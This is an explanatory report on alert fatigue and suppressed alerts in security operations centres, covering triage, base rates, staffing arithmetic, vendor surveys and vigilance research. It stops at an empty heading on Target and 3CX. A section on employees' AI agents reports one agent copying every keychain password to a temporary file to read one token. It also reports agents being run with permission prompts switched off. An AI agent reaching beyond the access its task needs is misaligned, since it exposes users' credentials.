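# Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres and the Checking of Suppressed Alerts

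## Alerts, triage and suppression in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, examines signs of intrusion and responds to attacks. Some organisations staff their own SOC and others hire an outside company. Much of the daily work starts from alerts, which are records that a detection rule or statistical model produces when activity on a system looks suspicious.

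Large SOCs receive more alerts than their analysts can open, so software drops, merges, closes or ranks down most of them before anyone looks. Most of the alerts that do reach an analyst turn out to need no response. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that a long run of such alerts causes. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), fatigued security teams may miss real incidents or respond to them late. Heavier filtering gives analysts some relief, but it also leaves more alerts unchecked, and one of those may come from a real attack.

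### From a login to a decision

Suppose an accounts clerk normally signs in from Leeds during office hours. One night at 03:10, someone signs in to her account with the right password from an address in another country. The company's identity system writes a log event containing the time, user name, network address and application. The event is one of a great many in the log, and nothing marks it as suspicious yet.

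A detection rule compares an event with a pattern. A simple rule might match any successful login from a country where the user has never been. Microsoft's cloud identity service includes a ready-made detection of this sort, called "unfamiliar sign-in properties". When an event matches, the rule produces an alert that lists the account, the address, the time and usually a severity grade.

The alert then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management platform), which gathers logs from across the network and analyses them together. One device may label the sender's address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and their clocks may be set to different time zones, so engineers have to reconcile the formats before the SIEM can compare the logs. Many detection rules run inside the SIEM because it is the only place where a rule can combine the 03:10 login with, for example, a mail-forwarding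 rule that appeared on the same account five minutes later. In *99% False Positives*, a study of SOC staff, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found that some practitioners use "alarm" for what the SIEM produces and "alert" for the output of single tools. Below, "alert" refers to both.

Triage comes next. It is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it or escalate it for deeper investigation. In the usual division of labour, first-tier analysts do the triage, second-tier analysts investigate incidents, and a third tier does forensics and hunts for intruders that no alert has revealed (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, 2026).

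The login event alone doesn't show whether the clerk is travelling, whether she uses a VPN (a service that routes her traffic through another location), or what the account has done since 03:10, so the first-tier analyst has to find out. A written playbook may list the steps, but Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) describe first-tier analysis as relying mainly on tacit knowledge and varying greatly between analysts. The analyst closes the alert if the clerk is on holiday and checking her mail, but escalates it if she is asleep in Leeds and the session is downloading payroll files. A colleague then locks the account.

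### What an alert can turn out to be

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the SOC of an American supercomputing centre and defined four terms worth distinguishing.

In a true attack, the attacker compromises a system or causes damage. In November 2021, for example, an intruder got into a database server at the centre through a user name that had no password, downloaded malicious software onto it and used it to scan other machines. An attack attempt is hostile but fails, as when an outsider scans the network for a way in and an automatic block cuts the scan off. A false positive, in the strict sense, is an alert about something that did not happen. Expel, which sells monitoring services, gives the example of a login flagged as coming from outside the United States when the address was in Kentucky. A benign trigger is a correct alert about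 activity with a legitimate explanation, such as a weak encryption key on a server that the organisation has cut off from the public network and is about to retire.

In this report, "attack alert" means an alert caused by a true attack. Alerts from failed attempts do not count, although many public datasets give all hostile traffic the same label.

SOC analysts commonly use "false positive" for both strict false positives and benign triggers, because in either case they close the alert and do nothing further. One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms were false positives, and the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers. Product documentation also mixes the two categories. Microsoft's guidance for Sentinel, its SIEM, lists deliberate security scanning from known addresses as a cause of false positives. Yet analysts closing a Sentinel incident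 must choose a reason from a menu that has a separate entry, "benign positive", for activity that is suspicious but expected. Elastic's *Entra ID Protection* rule guide puts frequent travellers and VPN users under "false positive analysis". The clerk on holiday would also come under that heading, even though the rule correctly detected a sign-in from an unfamiliar country.

Using "false positive" loosely for both problems does some harm because they need different fixes. In *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"*, Slowik (2022), then an engineer at the security vendor Gigamon, discusses a rule that detects someone listing the accounts in Active Directory, the user directory of a Windows network. Intruders list accounts before they spread to other machines, but the network's own servers also do it whenever they synchronise. If the rule fires when no listing took place, an engineer has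 to correct its logic. If it fires on synchronisation, the logic is sound and the rule needs more context, such as a list of the servers that synchronise. A team that deletes the rule because of its many "false positives" can no longer see the behaviour. Likewise, deleting the login rule because it fires when the clerk is on holiday would also remove the alert for a thief using her password.

The line between benign triggers and false positives is not always clear. An analyst in the Alahmadi study had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The researchers discuss the case alongside benign triggers, but by Slowik's test it looks more like a strict false positive, since no database command was involved.

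### Five ways for an alert to go unexamined

An exception in the detection rule can prevent the clerk's login from raising an alert. Microsoft's guidance for Sentinel shows how to exclude chosen addresses or users by adding a line to a sign-in rule. If an engineer has excluded the clerk because she travels a lot, the rule produces no alerts for her account. The login stays in the log, but someone would have to run the rule again without the exception to learn that the login would have matched.

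Merging combines separate alerts into one. When an outsider scans 200 machines, Zeek, the network monitor at the supercomputing centre, records a single summary alert that does not list the machines. An analyst may well read the summary, but nobody examines the separate alerts it replaced, and the details that distinguished them may be lost.

Automatic closure keeps a complete record of an incident but marks it as closed before anyone has opened it. Sentinel's automation rules close matching incidents at once and store a reason and a comment. By default such a rule expires after 24 hours, which limits the damage from a carelessly written one. Incidents can also close without an automation rule. Mariano (2024), in *Incidents in Microsoft Sentinel Auto-Closing Without Automation Rules*, asked on Microsoft's support forum why incidents, most of them about unfamiliar sign-ins, were being closed.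 A Microsoft moderator explained that the user's actions, such as passing a second identity check, can dismiss the risk at its source, and Sentinel then shows the incident as a benign positive.

A low-ranked alert stays open and visible, but software has sorted it below the point that analysts reach in a day. The next day's urgent alerts will be placed above it, so it may go unexamined even though nobody has decided that it is harmless.

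Alerts can also expire in the backlog. These alerts ranked high enough that someone intended to open them, but they waited too long. For example, a SOC might set its software to close every alert older than fourteen days. After a busy fortnight, the software would close alerts that the team would have examined in a quieter one.

From here on, a suppressed alert is one that no person examined because software dropped it, merged it, closed it, ranked it too low to be reached or let it expire. The queue is the alerts left for the analysts.

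An attack that raises no alert is a different failure from a suppressed alert, and checking suppressed alerts cannot uncover it. In the database intrusion of November 2021, Yang and colleagues found no alert from before or during the break-in. The first one came when the captured server began to scan 250 outside machines, and an intruder who had kept quiet might have stayed hidden. The remedies for attacks that raise no alert are better detection rules and threat hunting, which MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) recommends for finding adversaries who slip past routine alerting. Rule exceptions are a borderline case, but they count as suppression because the rule would have matched without the exception.

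Sources use "false negative" for two different errors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and Slowik use it for an attack that raises no alert, while Ndichu and colleagues use "false negative rate" for the share of malicious alerts that a filter suppresses. In this report, "miss rate" refers only to the filter's error.

### A worked example

A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them caused by real attacks. Its filter passes 500 alerts to the queue and suppresses the other 9,500. If an analyst needs 10 minutes per alert, examining all 10,000 would take about 1,667 hours a day, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts. Examining only the queue would take about 83 hours, or between ten and eleven shifts.

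| | Attack alerts | Other alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to the queue | 9 | 491 | 500 |
| Suppressed | 1 | 9,499 | 9,500 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The "other" column holds benign triggers, strict false positives and failed attempts together. Five measures follow from the table:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all alerts that are attack alerts | 10 ÷ 10,000 | 0.1% |
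| Suppression rate | Share of all alerts that the filter suppresses | 9,500 ÷ 10,000 | 95% |
| Miss rate | Share of attack alerts that the filter suppresses | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |
| Elusion rate | Share of suppressed alerts that are attack alerts | 1 ÷ 9,500 | about 0.01% |
| Queue precision | Share of the queue that consists of attack alerts | 9 ÷ 500 | 1.8% |

Queue precision is the measure closest to alert fatigue. The filter has raised the share of attack alerts in the queue from 0.1% to 1.8%, but an analyst still opens about 55 alerts for each attack alert. Ndichu and colleagues define fatigue more broadly, as present when any of three quantities exceeds a SOC's tolerance: the share of alerts that get no decision, the share of benign alerts that analysts judge malicious, or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The narrower definition, reduced attention, separates analysts' condition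 from the handling of alerts, because an unopened alert is not evidence that an analyst was tired.

The miss rate and the elusion rate are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the single suppressed attack alert, but different denominators. A security manager who wants to know what share of detected attacks the filter hides needs the miss rate, which is an alarming one in ten. An auditor who wants to know the chance that a randomly chosen suppressed alert belongs to an attack needs the elusion rate, which is one in 9,500 and sounds negligible. The term "elusion" comes from legal document review, where software sets aside documents as irrelevant and people read a sample of them to look for relevant ones it missed. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier* guide describes this procedure for users of the company's review software.

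A short formula connects the two:

elusion rate = miss rate × base rate ÷ suppression rate

With the numbers above, the elusion rate is 0.10 × 0.001 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.000105 (one in 9,500). Attack alerts are so rare here that the rate would be tiny even if the filter performed badly.

A useless filter in the same SOC might suppress all 10 attack alerts and fill the queue with 500 harmless ones. Its miss rate would be 100%, but its elusion rate would be only 10 in 9,500, or about 0.1%. Its owner could truthfully report that 99.9% of the suppressed alerts were harmless, compared with 99.99% for the filter that catches nine attacks out of ten.

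## Why there are more alerts than people can review

A detector can be right almost all the time and still raise mostly false alerts if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Axelsson worked this out for computer networks in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which generates 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study of the traces intruders leave, about 10 records per intrusion, so about 20 of the million records would come from intrusions.

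Two rates describe the detector. The detection rate is the share of intrusive records that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless records that do. An analyst with an alert on the screen needs a third number, the chance that this alert is real. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here I stands for an intrusion, A for an alert, and the upright bar for "given". P(A | I) is therefore the detection rate, P(A | not I) is the false-alarm rate, and P(I) is the share of records that are intrusive, 0.00002. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and errs on only one harmless record in 100,000. Then:

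P(I | A) = 0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

So one alert in three is false even with perfect detection. With a detection rate of 0.7, which Axelsson thought more realistic, about 42% of alerts are false.

The same result is easier to see by counting whole alerts. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the site gets two real alerts and one false one. At 1 in 1,000, it gets two real alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 2% are real, even though the detector still classifies 99.9% of harmless events correctly. Missing three in ten intrusions would change the share of real alerts much less. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as small as the base rate, which here is 2 in 100,000.

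Tightening a detection rule reduces false alarms, but it also makes the rule miss more variations of an attack. When Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests, the best detectors came close to it, and others had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those detectors are long gone, but the trade-off remains. Larger log volumes make the problem worse. A company that logs a billion events a day would get 10,000 false alerts a day from a detector that wrongly flags one in every 100,000. Axelsson expected this growth in false alerts because faster computers write more log data, and he doubted that intrusions would increase at the same rate.

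Bayes' rule also applies to the filter in the worked example. The base rate of attack alerts is 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000. The filter passes 9 of these 10 and 491 of the 9,990 other alerts (4.9%), so only 1.8% of the alerts in the queue are real (the queue's precision). For half the queue to be real, the filter would have to pass no more than 9 of the 9,990 other alerts while still passing 9 of the 10 attack alerts.

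The weak point of Axelsson's calculation is its inputs. He assumed the figure of two intrusions a day, which counts attempts, so the share of records from successful attacks would be even lower. He chose ten records per event for convenience and treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. He acknowledged that the probabilities were subjective and asked for measurements.

### Shifts, analysts and backlogs

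In the worked example, reviewing all 10,000 alerts takes about 208 eight-hour shifts a day, and reviewing only the queue takes about 10. If an analyst works 220 days a year and the SOC never closes, each daily shift requires about 1.7 analysts. The SOC would then need roughly 350 analysts to review all the alerts, or about 17 to review the queue. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is 2 to 10 people.

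SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) similarly calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks to give each alert 10 minutes. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which uses the company's AI platform as its illustration, but anyone can check the arithmetic. If anything, the figure understates the staff needed, because it counts only the analysts on duty each day.

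The ten minutes covers only triage, and a confirmed attack takes far more of analysts' time. In the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, 65% of the attacks with documented staffing took two or more analysts, and the investigation afterwards lasted 53 days on average. A team therefore has the least time for new alerts just after it has found an intruder.

Whether a team keeps up depends on its utilisation, which is the number of alerts that arrive in a period divided by the number the team can handle in that period. An analyst who spends 10 minutes on each alert can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift, so a team that works ten shifts a day can handle 480. If 500 arrive each day, utilisation is 1.04. Even this small excess adds 20 unopened alerts to the backlog each day, which makes 600 after a month and 7,300 after a year. The backlog keeps growing because its length doesn't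 slow arrivals or speed up the analysts.

An eleventh shift raises capacity to 528 alerts a day and lowers utilisation to 0.95. The backlog can then shrink, but only by 28 alerts a day, so a burst of 1,000 extra alerts takes about 36 days to clear. A twelfth shift cuts that to about 13 days. A SOC therefore needs a fair amount of spare capacity, because analysts can't use idle hours on a quiet day to review alerts that haven't arrived yet.

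No real backlog grows forever. Alerts expire, or someone closes them in bulk. But this means that a team with utilisation above one is suppressing alerts whether or not anyone decided to. Over time it must leave at least this share unexamined:

unexamined share = 1 − 1 ÷ utilisation

If the ten shifts faced all 10,000 alerts, the analysts would have about 20.8 times as much work as they could finish, and at least 95.2% of the alerts would go unexamined. A filter mostly determines which alerts go unexamined, and it can't reduce their share unless it also makes the analysts faster.

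### Four years of alerts at one SOC

Yang and colleagues provide some of the measurements that Axelsson wanted. Their SOC has nine members and protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. The SOC's network monitor, Zeek, raised 115,617,526 alerts in 1,329 days of records between April 2018 and July 2022.

The daily average was about 134,000 alerts until August 2020 and about 25,000 from December 2020 onwards. Single events caused large increases. Alerts rose in early 2018 because a new variant of Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices, was scanning the network heavily. They rose again in early 2022 because of scanning for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging software, and alerts from the centre's own logging systems. Staffing for the average would have left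 the centre with too few people in both periods.

In the second period the SOC also had a router that automatically blocked addresses behind certain alerts. It handled 44.9% of the alerts without an analyst, but still left about 13,764 a day. Reviewing those at 10 minutes each would take 287 eight-hour shifts a day. If all nine members had worked eight hours every day and done nothing else, they would have had 19 seconds per alert.

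The researchers then sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the second period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts | 3.95 million | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7.06 million | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3.42 million | 23.7% |

The 0.01% figure covers only the second period, and 1,101 of that period's 1,114 attack alerts came from the database intrusion of November 2021. Without that incident, 13 attack alerts would remain, or about one in 1.1 million alerts. Because the base rate counts alerts rather than attacks, a single intrusion that triggers many alerts can raise it more than eightyfold.

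The share of benign triggers is a lower bound. The researchers went through the alert categories with two SOC analysts and counted an alert as benign only on clear evidence. The largest benign groups were 2.7 million alerts from outside security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences, 2.6 million notices of logging failures, and 1.4 million alerts about outside domain names on the centre's own servers, mostly a by-product of joint projects. An analyst who knew about the contract or project could dismiss any of these quickly, but often nobody had written it down. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

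Blocking also caught harmless activity other than that scanner's. About 39% of the blocked alerts were benign triggers, although Yang and colleagues had expected to use all the blocked alerts as a ready-made list of attack attempts. Blocking the benign ones still saved the analysts time.

Merging also affected the count. Zeek's scan summaries omit the targets, so the researchers could identify the target machine in only 52% of the alerts. They found more targets by searching the network's connection logs for matching traffic. This expanded 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million and raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes its connection logs after two years because of their size, so this method doesn't work for older alerts.

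Four of the eleven true attacks in the four years raised no relevant network alert, so an analyst who reviewed every Zeek alert would still have missed them. All four involved a compromised user account. In one case Zeek raised two alerts, but neither was related to the attack. Account owners noticed two of the four attacks, and other people or tools noticed the rest.

Log entries are missing for two of the other seven attacks. The remaining five show how little an attack may stand out. When someone with an internal account mined bitcoin on the centre's machines, Zeek raised one alert about it, out of 24,921 that day. The SOC had begun to watch for mining only after an earlier case raised no alert. The database intruder set off far more alerts, with 1,100 from one server in under four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine over such a period. An analyst still did not recognise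 the attack until 07:11, though its first alert had come at 03:44.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. The data come from one SOC with an unusually open network, where legitimate researchers log in from all over the world. The alerts come from Zeek alone, so the true daily volume was higher, and the findings may not apply to alerts from software on individual computers. The "unknown" quarter may include true attacks that the SOC never found. Any such attacks are missing from the first row of the table, and so from the 0.01%.

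### What the surveys of unexamined alerts measure

One research centre can't show how common the overload is. Surveys reach more organisations, but the best-known recent figures come from companies that sell security software. A survey that Microsoft commissioned from the research firm Omdia found that 42% of alerts went uninvestigated. Vectra AI (2026), which sells attack detection, found that 63% went "unaddressed", according to Channel Insider's *Vectra AI Report Warns AI Gains Aren’t Boosting Resilience*. The Ponemon Institute surveyed practitioners for Crogl, which sells AI for SOCs, and CIO Dive reports that organisations detect and investigate 37% of their alerts, which leaves 63%. Prophet Security, which also sells AI for SOCs, got a much lower figure of 28%, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026).

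| Sponsor and source | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in Microsoft | 300, at firms with over 750 employees in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand | Alerts "going uninvestigated" | 42% |
| Vectra AI, in Channel Insider | 1,450 worldwide | Alerts left "unaddressed" | 63% |
| Crogl, in CIO Dive | 649 in North America | Alerts not "detected and investigated" | 63% |
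| Prophet Security, in Expert Insights | 250 | Alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or staff | 28% |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. In *Why Cyber Resilience is Lagging in the AI Era*, written for Vectra, Kimbrel (2026) writes that respondents "can only deal with" just over a third of their daily alerts. This sounds like an estimate of capacity, and the 63% is the remainder. Prophet's figure is narrower because it counts only alerts that went unexamined for lack of time or staff.

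The samples also differ in alert volume, and smaller volumes are easier to keep up with. Vectra's respondents receive an average of 2,992 alerts a day and Crogl's receive 4,330, but only a little over a quarter of the organisations in Prophet's survey receive more than 500.

"Investigate" can't mean the same thing in every survey. According to TechSpective, the average organisation in the Crogl survey has seven staff members handling 4,330 alerts a day. If they investigate 37% of these, each person investigates about 229 a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Prophet's respondents said an average investigation takes 75 minutes. At that speed, seven people could investigate 45 alerts a day, about 1% of the total. Dividing one survey average by another is crude, and software may do some of the investigating in Crogl's sample, but no plausible correction would account for the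 difference between two minutes and 75.

The starting point for the count matters at least as much. In the hypothetical SOC with ten shifts, a manager who counts from the 10,000 original alerts would report that 95% go unexamined. A colleague who counts from the queue of 500, of which the team opens 480, would report 4% for the same day. If respondents don't agree on whether an alert that software closed was ever "received", an average of their answers has no clear meaning.

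All four sponsors sell a remedy for overload, which is a reason to suspect that all four figures are too high, though this shared incentive can't explain why they differ. The answers are also self-reported estimates, and some are puzzling. Microsoft's survey, for example, puts false positives at 46% of alerts, but nobody can know how many of the 42% that went uninvestigated were false.

Other published figures for unreviewed alerts add little. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026), an article on a study of 25 million alerts by the vendor Intezer, reports that about 60% of alerts go unreviewed. The SANS Institute's web summary of the TandemTrace paper attributes to the institute's 2025 survey the finding that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. But the paper's abstract (Fuchs, 2026) cites that survey only for the finding that two-thirds of teams can't keep pace, and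 gives the near-half figure without a source. The summary of the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a survey with 444 responses, gives no figure for uninvestigated alerts.

The surveys also don't establish a trend. Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI* reported that Prophet's figure was about 40% in 2025, when it surveyed 282 people. The fall to 28% might reflect better tools, a different sample or the narrower wording. In Vectra's surveys, daily alerts fell from 3,832 to 2,992 in a year, but Techzine reports that teams still spend an average of 2.5 hours a day on triage.

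Together, the four surveys support only the modest claim that security staff in several countries, working with very different alert volumes, estimate that a quarter or more of their alerts go unexamined. This agrees with the staffing arithmetic, which doesn't depend on any sponsor. The estimates don't show how many of the unexamined alerts came from attacks.

### Alerts from employees' AI agents

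Employees' use of AI tools is a recent source of alerts. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) examined about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated triage. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's computer). The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

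Fishbein uses the 685% growth figure once for these alerts' share of all alerts and once for their number, and later mentions an 18-fold rise in six months without reconciling the two figures. Growth from a small base also tends to look dramatic. Still, the number rose every full month, so the 0.43% average over the whole data set probably understates the recent share.

Coding agents trigger these alerts because they do many things that intruders do, such as opening command shells, reading stored credentials, downloading packages and setting up network tunnels. Engineers wrote many of the detection rules before such agents existed. At several customers, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program set off a rule named "Ransomware Operations detected". At one customer, 55% of the AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict came from a single rule that fired when a developer's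 agent prepared its working environment.

Agents make alerts slower to triage as well as more frequent. If a suspicious command ran under an employee's account and she knew nothing about it, an intruder used to be a likely explanation. Now her agent may have run it, since it acts with her credentials and doesn't necessarily tell her about each step. The analyst therefore has to establish who or what ran the command before judging it.

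Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. None of the real attacks came from an organisation's own agent, and the clearest examples are phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. Some of those emails would count as attack attempts rather than real attacks under the definitions used here, unless a recipient fell for them.

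The 5.8% fits none of the usual categories. One agent copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file in order to read a single token. Nobody had attacked the machine and the agent was doing its job, but all the passwords were briefly exposed. In many other cases, users had started agents with the permission prompts switched off. Closing such an alert as a benign trigger would be technically correct but would leave the danger in place.

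Intezer's software suppressed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, escalated 5.4% to an analyst and flagged the rest for follow-up. It classified only 79.8% as "benign", so it must have suppressed at least 1.9%, around 1,400 alerts, that it had classified as "suspicious" or "malicious". Fishbein doesn't discuss these alerts.

For now, agents are a minor cause of overload. In the hypothetical SOC, 0.43% of alerts would be 43 a day, or about seven hours of work if analysts opened every one. Another eightfold rise would make that around 340 alerts a day, or seven shifts of work. If almost none of them came from attacks, the base rate would also fall a little further.

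## How people perform when almost every alert is harmless

Even if the hypothetical SOC could hire the roughly 350 analysts it needs to open all 10,000 alerts a day, it would probably still miss attacks. People often overlook things that seldom appear (the low-prevalence effect), notice less the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement), and respond less to alarms that are usually false (the cry-wolf effect). Hiring more analysts can shorten each person's watch, but it doesn't make attacks more common among the alerts.

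### Rare attacks are easier to miss

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested whether rarity makes people miss attacks in a security task. Participants did simulated clerical work, each handling 300 emails that contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so going from 20% to 10% would lower accuracy about as much as going from 2% to 1%.

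At the 1% rate, 300 emails contain only three attacks, so a single participant's score means little and the result depends on group averages. Clerical email work also differs from SOC triage, where finding attacks is the main job. The 1% rate is close to that of the worked example's queue, where 1.8% of alerts are attacks. But it is about 95 times the rate among the suppressed alerts, and the curve may not keep its shape at rates that low.

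Research on visual search had already shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. They also stopped searching each image sooner when tools were rare.

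Psychologists disagree about how many of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare are failures to see the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that people had been pressing "no" out of habit. Wolfe's group later found that, with harder images, the extra misses persisted even when participants could correct their answers. An analyst can also correct a mistake by reopening an alert, but only if she realises she closed it wrongly.

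Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox". As automation stops more attacks, fewer reach the human operator, who becomes more likely to miss those that remain. This applies to tools that block attacks, such as an email filter. By contrast, a triage filter that removes mostly harmless alerts raises the proportion of attack alerts in the queue, which should make the analysts better at spotting them. The low-prevalence effect then applies to the people who check the suppressed alerts.

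An attacker could also exploit this effect. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes "prevalence denial" attacks, in which the attacker floods a SIEM with harmless signals to wear down the analysts' attention before the real attack.

### Attention fades during a long watch

British radar operators in the Second World War began to miss signs of submarines after about half an hour at the screen. The Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his test, as Guidetti and colleagues describe it, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Occasionally it made a double step, and observers had to press a button when they saw one. Correct detections had fallen by 10% after the first 30 minutes of the two-hour test. Researchers have reproduced this decline many times, and it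 typically begins within 15 minutes.

McIntire and colleagues tested 20 military and civilian cyber defenders on a task closer to security work, in four 40-minute sessions each. The defenders memorised three suspicious combinations of network address and port, and pressed a button whenever one appeared. At the same time, they watched a graph of network traffic and reported when it crossed a red line. Their performance declined over time, and eye-tracker measurements such as blink frequency and pupil diameter changed with it.

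Guidetti and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real shifts. The task exercised at most three of the eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense requires of its network defence analysts. In another study, active-duty defenders worked 10.5 hours a day with very little rest, so a 40-minute session might have been a welcome break. The reviewers found only three tasks in the literature that simulate this kind of work, and the US Air Force owns all of them, which makes it hard for others to repeat the experiments.

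Mackworth's double step also lasted only a moment, whereas an alert in a queue stays on the screen until someone closes it. The vigilance decrement therefore applies most directly to someone watching a live dashboard. Analysts who work through a queue may still become less careful as the day goes on, but a clock test can't measure by how much. To the extent that time on task is the problem, more staff would help, because analysts could work shorter turns and switch to other duties in between.

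In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), researchers showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from that SOC and asked whether each indicated a true security problem, and why. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely justify the decision correctly. The 83% is their overall accuracy, and measuring a decline over a shift would require comparing decisions from the first and last hours.

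Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of an analyst's performance when attacks are rare. An analyst in the hypothetical SOC who closed all 500 alerts in the queue without reading them would be right 98.2% of the time and would miss every attack.

### Usually-false alarms get fewer responses

The cry-wolf effect concerns alarms that a person notices but may choose to ignore. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. Their participants worked on a main task while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when 25% were true. The others answered all of the alarms or none.

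Matching is a poor strategy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms misses three-quarters of the real emergencies. An analyst who matched the 1.8% rate of real alerts in the worked example would open only 9 of the 500 alerts. Analysts don't do this, because opening alerts is their job. A cry-wolf effect in a SOC would more likely appear as analysts spending less time on each alert or habitually dismissing alerts from a particular rule.

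Frequent false alerts do not always make people respond worse to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. The controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

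Those controllers could use their radar picture to judge each alert for themselves. A SOC analyst may not be able to do this without background information, such as the fact that the accounts clerk is on holiday. The 45% false-alert rate is also much lower than that of a queue in which 98% of the alerts need no response.

### What SOC staff say about false positives

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. But only six agreed that such systems were inadequate at detecting attacks, and seven disagreed.

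The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Analysts' trust in an alarm depended on its source. One incident responder had little "respect" for commercial products that gave a one-sentence description and hid their logic. Analysts had a higher opinion of alarms from rules they had written for their own organisation. If the cry-wolf effect occurs in SOCs, it may therefore build up separately for each tool or rule.

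Some pressures in these SOCs pushed analysts to report too many alarms. An engineer at a company that monitored other firms' networks said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported many to be safe. In other SOCs, managers judge analysts partly by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick decisions.

By contrast, 15 of the 18 analysts and managers interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) said that false positives were not a major issue. Only one of the eight analysts and two of the ten managers raised a high false-positive rate as a problem. The most common complaint, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that the SOC couldn't see which devices were on its network.

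Part of the disagreement may be about what "false positive" means. Kokulu and colleagues define it as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious. An analyst might read this as a detector error and answer that there are few, even if she closes benign triggers all day. In the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, benign triggers made up most of the supposed false positives, but this doesn't show that analysts mind them more than detector errors.

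Suppression may explain some of the rest. All of Kokulu's interviewees corrected false positives by hand as they came up, so they may have been describing the alerts that remained after this tuning. One manager said that he could eliminate every false positive if asked, but would then miss some real attacks.

Neither set of interviews can show how many attacks analysts miss, because analysts can't report an attack they closed as harmless if they never discovered the mistake. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that tedious checking can lead to burnout and desensitisation, but they didn't test whether it reduces accuracy.

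### Target and 3CX

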